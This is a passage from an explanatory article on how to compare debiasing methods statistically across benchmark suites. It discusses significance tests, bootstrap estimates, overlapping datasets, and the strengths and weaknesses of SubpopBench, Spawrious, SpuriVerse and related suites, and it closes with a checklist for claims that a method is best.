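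Comparing each method only with ERM also lowers the threshold, because there are 16 comparisons instead of 136. For 17 methods on 12 datasets, the threshold is then about 6.1, still slightly more than CRT's lead. For studies that need to compare every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures than the Nemenyi test.

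### Tests that use only two methods

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing mean-rank tests with tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared. The sign test counts wins. The Wilcoxon test also ranks the gaps by size, which makes it more powerful, but it assumes the gaps are symmetrically distributed. In their example with 54 datasets, the mean-rank test found a significant difference between two classifiers for seven out of ten choices of the other two classifiers in the comparison, while the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 every time.

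A bootstrap estimates how much the conclusion depends on the choice of datasets. It draws 12 datasets at random from the 12 in the suite, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the estimate. Any one dataset, such as Waterbirds, is missing from about 35% of the draws.

A Bayesian test gives the probability that one method is better than another. A simple version starts by treating every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the observed wins. Benavoli and colleagues prefer Bayesian tests to significance tests and cite more elaborate Bayesian versions of the sign and Wilcoxon tests.

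The next table applies these methods to SubpopBench's published scores without group labels.

| | CRT against ERM | CRT against DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets won by CRT | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Lead in mean rank (7.1 needed) | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Sign test | p = 0.15 | p = 0.39 |
| Wilcoxon test | p = 0.02 | p = 0.70 |
| Lead in mean score, with bootstrap standard error | 6.2 ± 2.6 | −0.2 ± 1.4 |
| Probability that CRT wins on most such datasets | 95% | 87% |

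CRT probably beats ERM on most datasets of this kind, but the evidence is weaker than the Wilcoxon result suggests. CRT stands out only because it did best among 16 alternatives, and correcting for 16 comparisons requires p below about 0.003. The gaps are also far from symmetric because CRT gains 33 points on CheXpert. The data hardly separate CRT from DFR on mean score, since DFR would lead in only about half of the bootstrap draws.

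Some papers count only the datasets on which one method is significantly better. Demšar argues against this because small advantages on many datasets can add up to strong evidence. If one method beat another on all 1,000 of 1,000 datasets, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance, even if no single lead was significant. The "never significantly worse" standard has the same weakness, since a method could meet it and still lose slightly on every dataset.

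### Near copies of the same dataset

All these tests treat datasets as independent. If the gap between two methods has an average correlation of ρ from one dataset to another, N datasets are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating the average gap. With 12 datasets and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than four.

One of SubpopBench's three chest X-ray datasets, CXRMultisite, consists of images from the sources of the other two. Zong and colleagues rank algorithms separately on 20 pairings of dataset and attribute, drawn from ten datasets. Treating these pairings as 20 independent datasets lowers the critical difference for 11 algorithms from 4.8 to 3.4, even though many pairings share the same images. They found that no algorithm significantly beat ERM even with this lower threshold, but a positive finding would have needed more caution.

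Rofin and colleagues propose correcting for overlap by dividing the datasets into families and giving every family the same total weight. Counting SubpopBench's three X-ray datasets as one leaves DFR ahead of CRT by 0.3 points instead of 0.2, so their overlap did not decide the winner. For designers who want to shrink a suite, *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a small set of measures that still represents a larger one.

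Near copies of a dataset are still useful for checking how repeatable a result is. In Bell and colleagues' results, LISA won on Waterbirds, only 0.3 points ahead of ReWeight, but ReWeight won on the near copy, Citybirds. If the winner changes between two datasets this similar, we learn little about either one from which method won.

### How existing suites measure up

No existing suite follows the whole procedure.

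| Suite | Strength | Main obstacle to ranking debiasing methods |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Same tuning procedure for all methods | In most of its datasets, shortcuts still help at test time |
| WILDS | Shifts from real applications | Few of its shifts were designed around a known shortcut |
| SpuCo | Control over how early networks learn the shortcut | Constructed tasks, which may not represent natural ones |
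| Spawrious | Two layouts of the spurious link, at three levels of difficulty | The same four dog breeds and six backgrounds throughout |
| SpuriVerse | 124 different shortcuts found in real questions | Compares models, prompts and training data instead of the usual debiasing methods |

DomainBed and WILDS are better suited to testing whether a model copes with a new place or time. *Spawrious* points out that the satellite images in WILDS have a different mix of labels in Africa than elsewhere, but that the test images are only several years newer and do not reverse this link. SpuCo, the suite by Joshi and colleagues that includes SpuCoSun, is closer to what a ranking of debiasing methods needs. Bell and colleagues note that well-tuned ERM was surprisingly robust on both SpuCo and DomainBed, so it is a demanding baseline on each.

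Spawrious has six datasets of generated dog photographs. In the three one-to-one datasets, each breed appears mostly against its own background in training (97% of images in one environment and 87% in the other) and against a different one in the test. In the three many-to-many datasets, one pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training and the other pair shares another two. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test. Every breed has the same number of images, so balancing the classes cannot help.

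The Spawrious results show that a ranking can easily change even within one suite. MMD-AAE, which makes the features of different training environments more alike, has the highest mean score of six methods with a ResNet-18 but the fifth highest with a ResNet-50. ERM has the lowest mean with the ResNet-50, but it trails MMD-AAE by only 0.04 points, and MMD-AAE is last by mean rank. CORAL has the highest published mean with that network, 77.46%, ahead of CausIRL at 77.20%. But CausIRL's six scores average 77.70%, so an arithmetic or printing error seems to have changed the winner. Readers can check the average because the table includes the score on each dataset.

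Spawrious set its difficulty levels according to how well ERM did, so a low ERM score on the hard versions is partly a result of that selection. It tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for ERM, with 20 trials. Each other method got ten more trials for its own settings but had to use the learning rate chosen for ERM. The six datasets also share breeds and backgrounds, so they provide less evidence than six independent datasets would.

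SpuriVerse tests models that answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, 11,225 of which GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 of its errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella suggesting rain on a sunny day, and human reviewers kept 194. For each of those, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. Each case contributes eleven questions, one for the original image and one for each generated image with the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364.

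With ten images per set, a 30-point gap is a difference of three images. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on both sets would show such a gap by chance about 13% of the time, and the team gave each case three chances to pass. Human review came first, which should reduce the number of false positives, but some of the 124 shortcuts may not be real.

Starting from GPT-4o's errors also biases the original images against GPT-4o. It ranked last of 15 models on the original images, at 17.3%, but third on the generated ones, at 47.2%. If a benchmark is built from one model's mistakes, that model should be left out of the ranking or ranked only on new examples. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

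SpuriVerse tests one form of debiasing, fine-tuning on generated misleading images. This raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. When the training data also included ordinary questions, accuracy was 64.8% on unseen shortcuts and 74.5% on ordinary questions. Which version is best depends on how often misleading images occur in use, so a suite should report both scores.

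### What generated data gains and loses

Designers can use image generators to fill combinations of shift, shortcut and group that no natural dataset covers, and to make rare groups as large as the test requires. Spawrious has 3,168 images for each pairing of breed and background that it uses, while CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. With a generator, designers can also change one property and keep the others fixed.

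The main drawback of generated images is that they aren't drawn from a population of real tasks. The 97% correlation in Spawrious was a design choice, so success at that level does not show how a method would handle the correlations in a hospital's records. Image generators can also add unintended patterns. If one tends to draw corgis smaller in snow, size becomes a second, unlabeled shortcut. Spawrious filters images by checking automatic captions for words such as "dog", which removes pictures without a dog but may leave in dogs of the wrong breed.

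Generated images may also be easier. Most models in SpuriVerse scored higher on them than on the originals, which Yang, Lee and colleagues attribute to simpler scenes. Selection probably contributes too, since the originals are images that GPT-4o had got wrong. A sensible compromise is to use generated data to find out why the ranking changes, and separate natural datasets for the ranking itself.

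### A checklist for claims that a method is best

1. Best on which tasks, and do the datasets represent them?
2. Best by mean score, mean rank or head-to-head wins, and did the researchers choose the rule in advance?
3. Does the method still lead without its best dataset, or without the weaker versions of it in the table?
4. Did every method have the same group labels, network and number of tuning trials, or did the researchers copy some scores from other papers?
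5. How many examples are in the smallest test group, and how many of them does the lead amount to?
6. How many seeds did they run, and does the lead exceed the variation between them?
7. How many datasets remain after counting near copies as one?
8. What happened to average accuracy and precision?
9. Can anyone download the individual predictions and check?
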